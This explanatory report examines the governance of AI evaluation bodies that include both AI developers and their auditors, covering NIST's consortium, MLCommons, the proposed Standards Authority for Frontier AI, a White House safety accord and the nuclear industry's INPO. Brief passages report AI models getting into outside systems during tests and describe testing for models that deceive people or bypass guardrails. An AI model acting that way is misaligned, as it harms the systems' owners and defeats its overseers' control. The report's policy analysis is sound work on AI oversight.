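# Governance of AI evaluation bodies whose members include auditors and the organisations they audit

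## What a mixed-membership evaluation body is

A mixed-membership evaluation body is an organisation that sets or applies the rules for checking AI systems and whose members include both the companies that build the systems and the outside organisations that examine them. Finance, nuclear power and web security have used similar arrangements for decades. The AI versions are only a few years old, most are voluntary, and they differ a good deal in what they can do.

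The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement, runs one such body, the NIST AI Consortium. The members that NIST listed in October 2026 include OpenAI and Anthropic, which build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems), and METR, a non-profit that tests such models for dangerous capabilities. METR grew out of a team at the Alignment Research Center, which *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) listed as a partner of both companies. One of the consortium's task groups drafts a standard for testing AI systems. A developer and the organisation that examines its models can therefore both help to write the standard that others will later use to decide what counts as passing a test.

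Small technical choices in such a document can greatly affect what an evaluation finds. Suppose a standard asks the evaluator to check whether a model will help with some forbidden task, and the model complies on one try in a hundred, independently each time. If the standard requires ten tries, the evaluator has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096). If it requires 300, the chance is about 95 per cent for the same model. The developer has a commercial reason to prefer ten tries, and an evaluator that bills for its time may have a reason to prefer 300. The customer who will use the model has no say in the choice unless the body gives customers one.

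### The terms

The *audited firm* is the organisation whose systems or practices are being examined, in AI usually the developer of a model. An *auditor* is any outside organisation that examines the firm against a standard or a claim, and an *evaluator* is an auditor that tests AI systems or examines AI developers. A *relying party* acts on the result without having paid for it, such as a hospital choosing a model, a regulator or the public. Some relying parties already have money at stake. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), published by the British technology trade association techUK, reports that investors ask for evidence of outside checks before they buy into a company and that insurers consider it when deciding on cover.

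A *standard* is a written rule that specifies the requirements for a system and how an auditor must check them. *Accreditation* is formal recognition by a separate body that an auditor is competent and impartial. It applies only to the auditor, so a model examined by an accredited auditor may still be bad, in which case the auditor should fail it.

A *conflict of interest* is a tie, such as payment, ownership or a hoped-for job, that gives someone a reason to judge on something other than the evidence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes METR's policy, which asks staff to imagine publishing the full details of a tie and then to judge whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment". *Capture* is the steering of a body's rules or decisions towards the interests of those it exists to check. The two often occur together,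 but either can occur without the other. Conflicted members can still write a demanding standard if their interests oppose one another, and a committee can be captured without any financial ties if everyone defers to the developers because only they know how the models work.

Audited firms can capture an evaluation body without lowering its pass mark. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could overlook the most consequential risks, or protect AI companies more than it protects people. The way work is divided between developers and outside assessors can cause this without being obvious. For example, a 2023 framework by Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind left tests of a model's capabilities mainly to developers and gave outside parties the task of assessing broad effects on society.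 Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought readers could see this as an attempt to relieve the labs of responsibility for misuse, though it could also have an innocent explanation, since developers have the best access to their own models. It is hard to tell from outside which explanation is right, and the same is true of almost any technical proposal that an audited firm makes about its own audit.

### Four jobs, and what happens when one body does several

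Bodies of this kind may do any of four jobs:

1. Write standards, including test methods and pass marks.
2. Approve auditors, by accrediting them or by keeping a list of those whose work counts.
3. Carry out tests, or commission an auditor to carry them out.
4. Punish breaches, for instance with a public finding, a fine or expulsion.

Membership of a body that only writes standards has limited value. A developer that dislikes the standard can ignore it, and an auditor that thinks it too weak can work to a stricter one and publish the results. If the body also approves auditors, that auditor needs the goodwill of the people who wrote the standard. If it commissions the tests as well, its committees decide which auditors get work. If it can also punish, a vote about the number of tries in a test is also a vote about which companies face a penalty. Each added job gives members more reason to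 fight over seats, and leaves a member who loses a fight with fewer alternatives to the body.

There is still a case for including auditors and the organisations they audit in the same body. Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed an international consortium of developers and third-party evaluators that would produce standards, decide which evaluations matter most, delegate them to evaluators and handle accreditation. Their main argument was that a central hub would make coordination easier. If ten developers each deal separately with ten evaluators, there are 100 relationships, each with its own contract and access rules, whereas a hub would reduce that to 20. (These numbers are only an illustration, but the paper's diagram shows the same structure.) They also hoped that a hub would discourage races to the bottom and stop evaluators from concentrating on a few risks while neglecting others.

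The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes a similar complaint, that safety claims still rest on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. It proposes a separate institution for accreditation and funding. Both proposals call for a coordinating institution, and the important difference for a designer is whether the audited firms should belong to it.

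### Why each side joins

The most obvious attraction for developers is a single set of tests. A company that sells to banks in London and hospitals in Singapore would rather pass one recognised test than answer a different questionnaire from every buyer. In the AI Verify Foundation's *What our general members say*, one company expects the foundation's tools to help firms show compliance with a proper standard, "thus lowering the time and cost of getting to market". Members write such statements for publicity, so they are evidence of little beyond the reasons companies are willing to give.

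Credibility is the other attraction. The Frontier Model Forum, a body of frontier developers, lists three uses for outside assessment: confirming a company's safety claims, adding an independent method, and supplying expertise the company lacks. An assessment can confirm safety claims only if outsiders trust the assessor, and a developer cannot create that trust alone.

Developers also want to influence what testing standards say. When NIST circulated an outline of its draft standard for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the Frontier Model Forum welcomed the chance to give input and drew on its member firms' technical expertise in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025). NIST can use that expertise, but it comes from companies whose models auditors may later test against the standard.

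Auditors have a more pressing need, which is access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that developers decide who may examine their models and in what form. Researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes the two usual ways evaluators get access. The company either volunteers for an evaluation or commissions and pays for one, and it controls the terms in both cases. An evaluator that negotiates alone with a company many times its size has little bargaining power. A body in which evaluators and developers write the access rules jointly gives evaluators a stronger position, at least in principle.

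Evaluators want resources and influence as well as access. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, an evaluator and member of the NIST consortium, warns that evaluations inside companies may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Auditors also have a commercial interest in shaping standards, because an auditor whose method becomes the standard starts with an advantage over its rivals. The British government estimates that the domestic market for AI assurance, the commercial name for this kind of checking, was worth £1.01 billion in 2024 and could reach £18.8 billion by 2035. A mixed-membership body therefore has to guard against auditors' private interests as well as developers'.

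The best argument for having auditors and AI developers write standards in the same body is that each group knows things the other does not. Developers know how they trained a model, what their internal tests found and which safeguards they have switched on. Auditors that have worked with several developers know how those developers' practices compare and which tests a model can pass without being safe. It is an open question whether the body can draw on both groups' knowledge without giving developers control of it.

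### The bodies that exist now

Four present bodies mix the two sides to some degree. The last two rows of the table are one-sided bodies, for comparison.

| Body | Who belongs | Jobs | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Consortium (US) | About 190 organisations: developers, evaluators, accounting firms, customers, universities, civil society | Drafts standards and test methods | None over AI products |
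| MLCommons | More than 125 companies, academics and researchers | Writes benchmarks and grades systems | Its grades, which buyers may use or ignore |
| AI Verify Foundation (Singapore) | Developers, testers, accounting firms, users of AI | Develops testing frameworks and software | None stated over members |
| UK AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium | Professional, standards, accreditation and measurement bodies, a research institute, two experts; industry advises | Drafts a code of ethics and a skills framework for auditors | Voluntary code, probably with a register |
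| Frontier Model Forum | Frontier developers | Identifies best practice, supports research, shares information | None stated over members |
| AI Evaluator Forum | Twelve research and evaluation organisations | Sets conditions for independent evaluation | Voluntary adoption |

The NIST consortium began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with more than 280 organisations. NIST's *AISIC Member Perspectives*, from that period, gives the consortium's purpose as supporting safe and trustworthy AI. In May 2026, NIST renamed the consortium, reopened it to new members and gave it a new emphasis on measurement, innovation and adoption, citing federal policy as the reason. The government sets the consortium's direction, whatever the balance among its members. Six task groups do the work. The testing group produces "zero drafts", early versions of standards that NIST then submits to private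 standards organisations, so members shape the initial text but don't decide the final version.

NIST screens applicants for technical capability and admits them first come, first served, which does nothing to balance AI developers against evaluators. The October membership list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the Frontier Model Forum. The evaluators on it include METR, Apollo Research, FAR AI, Irregular and RAND, but not the AI Evaluator Forum. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members sign an agreement that limits their public statements about the consortium to one approved paragraph, which includes the sentence that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium. Members who want to publish an opinion piece must send it to NIST for clearance. The only sanction the FAQs mention is unspecified "appropriate action" against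 members who go beyond the approved wording. These restrictions protect NIST's name, but they would also make it awkward for an evaluator to object publicly to a weak draft.

MLCommons goes further, because it both writes a test and grades systems with it. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* describes the organisation as a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business leagues. Its members fund it. Its safety benchmark, AILuminate, came from a working group that included academics, civil society representatives and technical experts from Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). Some of these companies sell the kind of system the benchmark grades.

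AILuminate grades systems on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that each grade depends on a comparison with reference models, chosen from the safest accessible ones with fewer than 15 billion weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and fairly open licences. Whoever chooses the reference models therefore influences every system's grade. MLCommons rightly tells readers not to rely on the benchmark alone, though buyers in a hurry will still look at the grade. MLCommons' *Our Five Key Principles* prefers "grudging consensus over 51/49 votes" for the organisation's own decisions. A narrow majority of developers therefore could not easily push a change through, and a determined minority could delay one.

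The AI Verify Foundation is wholly owned by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. Its members include Alibaba Cloud and Ant Group, which develop AI, and Bureau Veritas, BABL AI and Advai, which test or audit it. Some members, such as Accenture, fit neither group. Accenture designs and deploys AI for clients, and it has partnered with Anthropic to set up an evaluation practice, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Any body that gives auditors and audited firms separate votes will have to decide which group a company like Accenture belongs in.

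AI developers have a less direct role in Britain. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) considered three models for assuring the quality of auditors' work in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, and one of its first steps was to convene a consortium to build an AI assurance profession. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists the founding members as BCS, the chartered institute for IT; the national accreditation, standards and measurement bodies; the Chartered Quality Institute; the Ada Lovelace Institute; and two individual experts. No AI developer is a founding member, but companies that build, buy and deploy AI take part through an Industry Advisory Group under techUK. In its first year the consortium is to produce a code of ethics, a skills framework and a list of the information that auditors need from the firms they examine. The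 list will test this arrangement, because the firms that hold the information can advise on the list but have no founding seat from which to block it.

Two existing bodies each represent one side, either developers or evaluators. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that identifies best practice, supports research and shares information about risks to public safety and national security. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. The AI Evaluator Forum published its first standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, in December 2025. Its open letter of September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, asks that frontier companies neither own nor govern the organisations that evaluate them. This condition does not address whether companies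 and their evaluators may jointly govern a third organisation that writes the tests.

Keeping developers out of the membership does not guarantee independence either. In an essay, Bak-Coleman traced the funders and former employers behind the AI Evaluator Forum's members and repeatedly found that wealthy investors in AI companies also fund charities, that the charities fund evaluators, and that staff move among all of them. The essay does not show that any of these ties changed a finding, and Bak-Coleman says that individual conduct is not the point. But a relying party who worries about evaluators and developers sharing a committee should also worry about shared funders, which a membership list will not reveal.

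None of the six bodies claims the power to fine a developer or hold back a model, and none yet decides which auditors' work counts. Developers are now planning another body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, so what it will do and who will sit on it are still undecided.

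## The industry bodies planned for frontier AI

The plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) goes back to an essay that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published on 14 July 2026. He wanted a new testing body under US government oversight. By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to found one without that oversight.

When Hassabis wrote, developers could already show the government their models before release. In May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing centre inside NIST, signed voluntary early-access agreements with several leading developers, according to the accounting firm EY. In June, an executive order set up voluntary federal vetting of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, Newsday reported. But that same month a mandatory export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful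 models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without established rules to guide the talks. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in an Axios interview, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

### The Hassabis proposal

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private, industry-funded organisation that oversees US brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The body would first choose a set of benchmarks, or standard tests of what an AI model can do. A model that passed certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class" and its developer as a "Frontier Lab". Weaker models, for instance from startups or universities, would be exempt.

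A Frontier Lab would share each new model with the body up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk areas. They would also check whether a model working as an agent deceives people or tries to bypass its safety guardrails. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories would help with tests that bear on national security. Read literally, "up to 30 days" is a maximum, and the essay sets no minimum. A lab could therefore comply by sharing its model a week before launch, which may be too little time to test an agent that works for days at a time.

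The body would revise its tests often, perhaps every quarter, and drop those that had become too easy. At first it would write them in consultation with the labs being audited. Later it would build its own held-out tests, which the labs could not see in advance, because a lab that knows the questions can train a model to do well on those and little else. Hassabis gives no date for this change.

Most of the money would come from industry, which Hassabis justifies by the cost of hiring world-class researchers and buying the computing power needed for large-scale testing. The board proposed in the essay includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives. In the Axios interview, Hassabis described a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award (computer science's highest honour), alongside people from industry, government and the open-source world.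 Neither version reserves a seat for auditors, though an evaluator could presumably sit as an independent expert. Under the essay's proposal, auditors would have a supporting role, helping with assessments and with developing new tests.

Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the testing had proved "effective and robust", passing it could become a condition of releasing a frontier model in the United States, whether the model was American or foreign, open or closed. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger grew. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory, or by when. This is a serious gap because a developer that prefers the voluntary stage could prolong it by repeatedly claiming that the tests were not robust enough. Yoshua Bengio, the deep-learning pioneer who directs research at the non-profit LawZero,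 accepted the practical case for starting voluntarily but asked for "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. He also wanted independent audits of whether companies had met the body's standards.

### The White House draft

The proposal quickly found support. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists endorsements from Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman and favourable comments from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. David Sacks, who had been the Trump administration's lead on AI and generally opposed regulating technology, preferred the idea to direct government regulation. *AI's manifesto war* (Axios, 2026) describes different plans from other industry leaders. Ten days after Hassabis's proposal, Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that open models help American developers and cyber defenders. Three days later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory safety testing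 and a government agency with the power to block unsafe models, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft.

The White House was already considering a version of the FINRA idea. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report of 17 July, based on unnamed sources, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal and that White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. The SEC would have overseen the new body, and was the natural choice because it is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them.

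That draft never became an executive order. The published explanations come from unnamed sources cited by The Information, a technology news outlet. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the administration. A longer summary in Chinese, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李 on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, attributes it to public opposition from Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Both explanations could be true, since the two executives' objections would have helped officials who disliked the draft. The White House then reportedly told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government took further action.

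Meanwhile, the administration continued its own voluntary vetting, largely in private. On 4 August it invited Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies to review a draft framework for testing models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that it had no plans to publish the document. Outside auditors cannot check a model against a framework they are not allowed to read. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs were unhappy that the framework would not be published.

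### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports. Almost everything more specific, including the name SAFA, comes from "people familiar with the matter" cited in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (24 September). They said the three companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. As of early December, the companies do not appear to have announced a launch, a charter or a chief executive.

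According to 李, the plan gives SAFA four tasks:

1. Support outside testing of models before deployment. Stan describes this as setting the standards for such tests.
2. Write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
3. Specify how labs should carry out the safety promises they have already made voluntarily.
4. Certify independent auditors and auditing organisations.

The fourth task goes furthest beyond what existing bodies do, and it would give evaluators a reason not to criticise SAFA's testing standard. The second task also directly affects the founders. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed incidents this year in which their models got into outside systems during tests, and SAFA's rules would affect how much the public learns about any similar incidents in future.

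The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. CAISI already does some of this work, but some members of the group doubt that it has the resources for the increasingly complex tests that frontier models need. They want to add tests and evaluations on top of CAISI's. Nobody has settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work or avoid duplicating it. This matters to developers because two testers may want the same model in the same few weeks before launch. A developer with an awkward result from one tester could also advertise a better result from the other.

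SAFA's membership is also unsettled. Meta and many developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are not expected to face assessment in the first round. They could come under SAFA's standards later if their models cross a capability threshold that SAFA would set. It is unclear from the reports whether a company that comes under the standards would also get a vote on them. The reports do not mention votes for auditors, customers or the public either, so SAFA may license auditors but have only developers as members.

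Stan notes that nobody has set out what enforcement powers SAFA would have. FINRA, backed by the SEC, can fine a brokerage firm and bar it from the business. A private association of AI developers could presumably expel a member or publish a finding against it, but it is hard to imagine SAFA expelling Google, one of its three founders and a likely source of much of its money.

The names under discussion show that the founders want prominent people as chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. 李 lists Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. The possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded and heads METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. The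 working group had not formally approached some of these people, and some may no longer be under consideration. Barnes and Christiano illustrate a problem that any such body will face. Few people have the right experience, and most of them have ties to an organisation that SAFA would assess or certify.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after the SAFA report, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The accord is also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). It is about a page long, excluding signatures, and sets out "four layers of controls and auditing" (quoted in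 Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, goes through the layers:

1. The company runs internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. It also makes sure that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a phrase that The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) quotes.
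2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into "laws or regulations", but for now it creates no legal duty and, as Duball notes, it came with no enforcement mechanism. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other". But none of the four layers lets one company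 inspect another, and each company hires its own auditor. Amodei and Zuckerberg both described the accord as "a start", and Trump spoke of perhaps adding a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools.

The third layer is the important one for auditors, but it only has them judge whether the controls chosen by the developer work. Suppose a company designs a filter to stop nine in ten requests for help with a dangerous pathogen, and it does. The auditor can truthfully report that the control works as intended, but the accord sets no standard for whether nine in ten is good enough.

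The accord does not define "independent", and Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it also leaves open who may carry out the assessments and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could then keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai's example is an evaluator that helped design the controls it now examines, agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report. A customer who reads only the conclusion could mistake it for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai asks for minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins and outside review of the assessors' quality.

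Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter entry requirements, but the objection is right. The four layers would not rule out an auditor that gets most of its income from the developer, or one in which the developer owns shares. SAFA's plan to certify auditors could fill this gap, but then three of the accord's six signatories would be deciding what "independent" means for their own auditors.

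### The case for and against an industry body

Supporters of an industry body can point out that the federal government is not supervising AI developers. Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters technical change had overtaken the proposals in an earlier House report on AI. CAISI has struggled to keep a director. According to Kahn, the administration replaced its first choice, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic, and the next director, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. If developers wait for a federal supervisor, they will keep releasing models in the meantime with whatever checks each of them chooses.

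An industry body could also move faster than an agency. It could realistically revise its tests every quarter, which would be very hard for a regulator that must consult the public on each change. But this speed is untested so far. Hassabis hoped in July to have the body running "before year-end", and the companies still seem to be working out what it would do.

AI developers have relevant expertise and own most of the computing power for testing. This is a good reason for their staff to help build the tests and for the companies to pay for the computers. It is a much weaker reason to let the companies decide what counts as a pass, since that decision depends on how much risk other people should bear.

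The main objection is that firms would be writing their own rules with no one overseeing them. Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, sees this as part of a wider trend in which AI providers, rather than regulators, set the standards for their own systems. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, argues that FINRA's self-regulation works only because the SEC oversees it, and that SAFA has no such overseer and is unlikely to get one. Critics think FINRA is too lenient with large brokerages even with SEC oversight. An AI body that copies FINRA's funding without its supervisor would lack the oversight meant to control the conflict of interest that this funding creates.

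Austin also objects that the public has no role in these plans, and cites a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they meant slower development. Respondents may not have thought much about what slower development would involve, but the poll makes it harder for the founders to claim that the public would rather leave the matter to them.

Competition law complicates the plan further. AI companies have complained for weeks that antitrust law, which forbids rivals to collude, is the biggest obstacle to working together on safety. Austin reads the accord's clause on regular meetings as something like "a soft antitrust waiver", but also as a threat the administration can hold in reserve. The administration could tolerate joint standards it likes and still prosecute a joint slowdown it opposes. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer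 protection and competition law, revealed an investigation into several signatories the morning after they signed. SAFA's founders would therefore take a legal risk if they used it to coordinate a pause, one of the more ambitious uses Hassabis had in mind.

Rivals fear that SAFA will shut them out. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez runs a competitor, but safety rules can put some companies at a disadvantage. Whoever sets the threshold for a "frontier" model decides which companies must pay for testing. Some rules are also easy for a closed developer to follow but impossible for an open one. For example, Hassabis would have labs help fix critical weaknesses discovered after release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it overnight, but one that has published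 the weights cannot recall the copies others have downloaded.

The same fact is also an argument for testing open-weight models more strictly before release, because a mistake is permanent. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open models might have today's dangerous cyber capabilities and far graver biological and nuclear ones. A demanding test for open models could therefore be sensible safety policy and also hurt the founders' competitors. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which purpose a given rule serves unless open-weight developers help write it and can publish their objections. Leaving them out also harms safety, because a voluntary club of three American firms has no power over developers such as the Chinese company Moonshot. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Kahn describes as almost equal to the top models of OpenAI and Anthropic.

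Some doubt that a new body is needed. SAFA's three founders already belong to the Frontier Model Forum. 李 reports that one unnamed person who had been involved with the forum remarked that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another institution. That criticism would not apply to SAFA if it did something the forum cannot, such as refusing to certify an auditor that one of its founders had hired.

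### Five questions from the Council on Foreign Relations

In July, while the White House was still considering a body under federal oversight, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, published *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article on what the plan left unresolved. Two of its three writers had held senior government posts in AI, Vinh Nguyen at the National Security Agency and Elham Tabassi at NIST. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy considered the FINRA form reasonable and thought the details would decide whether the institution lasted. The five questions they raised also apply to SAFA, and most are harder to answer without the government involved.

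*Independence* comes first on their list. They compare an industry-funded evaluator to a credit-rating agency paid by the companies whose bonds it rates, an arrangement that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA addresses this problem with a board on which public governors outnumber industry ones. The authors doubt that this is enough, because the public members' interests can shift over time, which they call "composition drift". They propose separating the writing of safety specifications, the shared testing infrastructure and the evaluations from one another, and keeping industry money out of the writing of specifications.

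The SAFA proposal raises a national security problem that FINRA has never had to deal with. A test might show that a model can find a way into a power grid's control system, and that finding would be a secret worth stealing. A body with early access to every lab's models would be among the most valuable espionage targets in the world. If intelligence agencies control it too closely, it becomes their subsidiary without their safeguards, but if they stay away, dangerous capabilities may go unexamined until an adversary finds them. The proposal suggests three levels of disclosure from the first day: public ratings, findings confidential to the lab, and classified details. SAFA could manage the first two by itself, but the third needs cleared staff and a government willing to work with them.

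The body needs *legitimacy* both abroad and at home. Governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will hesitate to accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards. Americans worried about jobs, privacy and inequality will not trust a body that measures only the risks that companies and security agencies fear. The authors propose reserving seats for allied governments and public-interest groups. Foreign acceptance also matters commercially to SAFA's founders, because they still face a second round of tests if a buyer in Seoul ignores their certificate.

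On *access and talent*, the paper adds that developers give evaluators permission for one release at a time, under a non-disclosure agreement. A body that depends on such permission can examine only what developers allow. The three companies might grant more access to a body they founded themselves, but they might equally write the limits into its charter. People who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way are even scarcer than access, and they increasingly work for the developers.

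The last problem is measurement, which a better constitution for the body would not solve. There is no settled science of assessing frontier models. Benchmarks stop being useful for comparing the best models once they all score near the top, published results often omit their uncertainty, and a certificate may no longer describe a system after its developer changes it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose that the body certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a model at a single point in time, and that it state plainly that its early evaluations carry only provisional confidence. Developers who had paid for those evaluations and wanted to show them to customers would have an incentive to play down that caveat.

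## Deciding whether a mixed body will work

Whether the firms in an industry can police one another depends largely on what a careless firm gains and who bears the cost of its mistakes. In an industry of 26 equal firms, skimping on safety might save one firm £10 million a year and cost the industry an expected £100 million in lost business. The careless firm bears a twenty-sixth of that loss, about £4 million, so it still gains about £6 million. The other 25 lose about £96 million between them, which gives them a strong reason to inspect and penalise it. If their inspectors catch skimping half the time, a penalty of a little over £12 million makes it unprofitable. If the industry had only three firms, the careless one would lose about £33 million, and no penalty would be needed to deter it.

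Skimping costs a firm more than it saves when *D/n + pF > s*, where *D* is the damage to the industry, *n* the number of firms that share it equally, *p* the chance of detection, *F* the penalty and *s* the saving. This leaves out harm to people outside the industry, which costs the firms nothing unless someone makes them pay for it. The formula still shows roughly when self-government may work, which is when one member's failure damages them all, there are few members, others can observe the results, and somebody can punish a member that performs badly.

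Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses three ways self-regulation goes wrong. Bad performers join to benefit from the group's good reputation (adverse selection), members make less effort than they promised (moral hazard), and some firms rely on others to maintain the shared reputation (free riding). Other scholars think formal penalties matter less than this implies, because executives dislike embarrassment in front of their peers and learn norms and better methods from one another. The nuclear, web and chemical industries have tried self-regulation, with very different results.

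### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence" alongside strict federal rules, and in December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do that. They expected the public to blame all of them for the next accident, a shared risk reflected in the title of Joseph Rees's 1994 history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*.

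The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. At that time INPO inspected each of the 66 US nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks preparing, two weeks at the plant and another week or two on the report. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The loans gave INPO current expertise, and the loaned staff took ideas from other plants back to their utilities. INPO also matched industry salaries, which government regulators usually can't.

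INPO has no separate class of auditors among its members. The utilities it audits fund it in proportion to the number of reactors they own, their chief executives hold most of its board seats, and they lend it some of its staff. This conflict of interest is nearly as complete as it could be, so the fact that INPO did not become a formality needs explaining.

Part of the answer is how INPO uses its grades, which run from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president told the 26 chief executives, in a private room, every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. A former chief nuclear officer compared that grade to an Academy Award. About 40 per cent of sites got a 1, slightly more got a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent got a 3 or 4.

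Insurance gave utilities a financial incentive in addition to the embarrassment. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an industry-owned mutual insurer, charged lower premiums for sites with top grades. No utility had ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show NEIL that it had equivalent oversight, and NEIL's board would quickly have discussed withdrawing the utility's cover.

INPO gave its assessments only to chief executives and site managers. NEIL could read the grades at INPO's office but could not take copies. INPO removed the site's name when it shared a lesson with other plants, but it notified the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), of serious problems at a particular plant. This secrecy makes it easier for managers to admit faults, but people living near a plant cannot find out whether it was graded 1 or 4, and outsiders cannot check whether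 INPO grades too leniently.

### What happened at Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, is the best-known test of INPO's power. The National Commission credited INPO's concerns with prompting the NRC to shut the plant in 1987. INPO's own account, in a letter by its president, Zack Pate, is less flattering. John Austin (1988), the president of Philadelphia Electric, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

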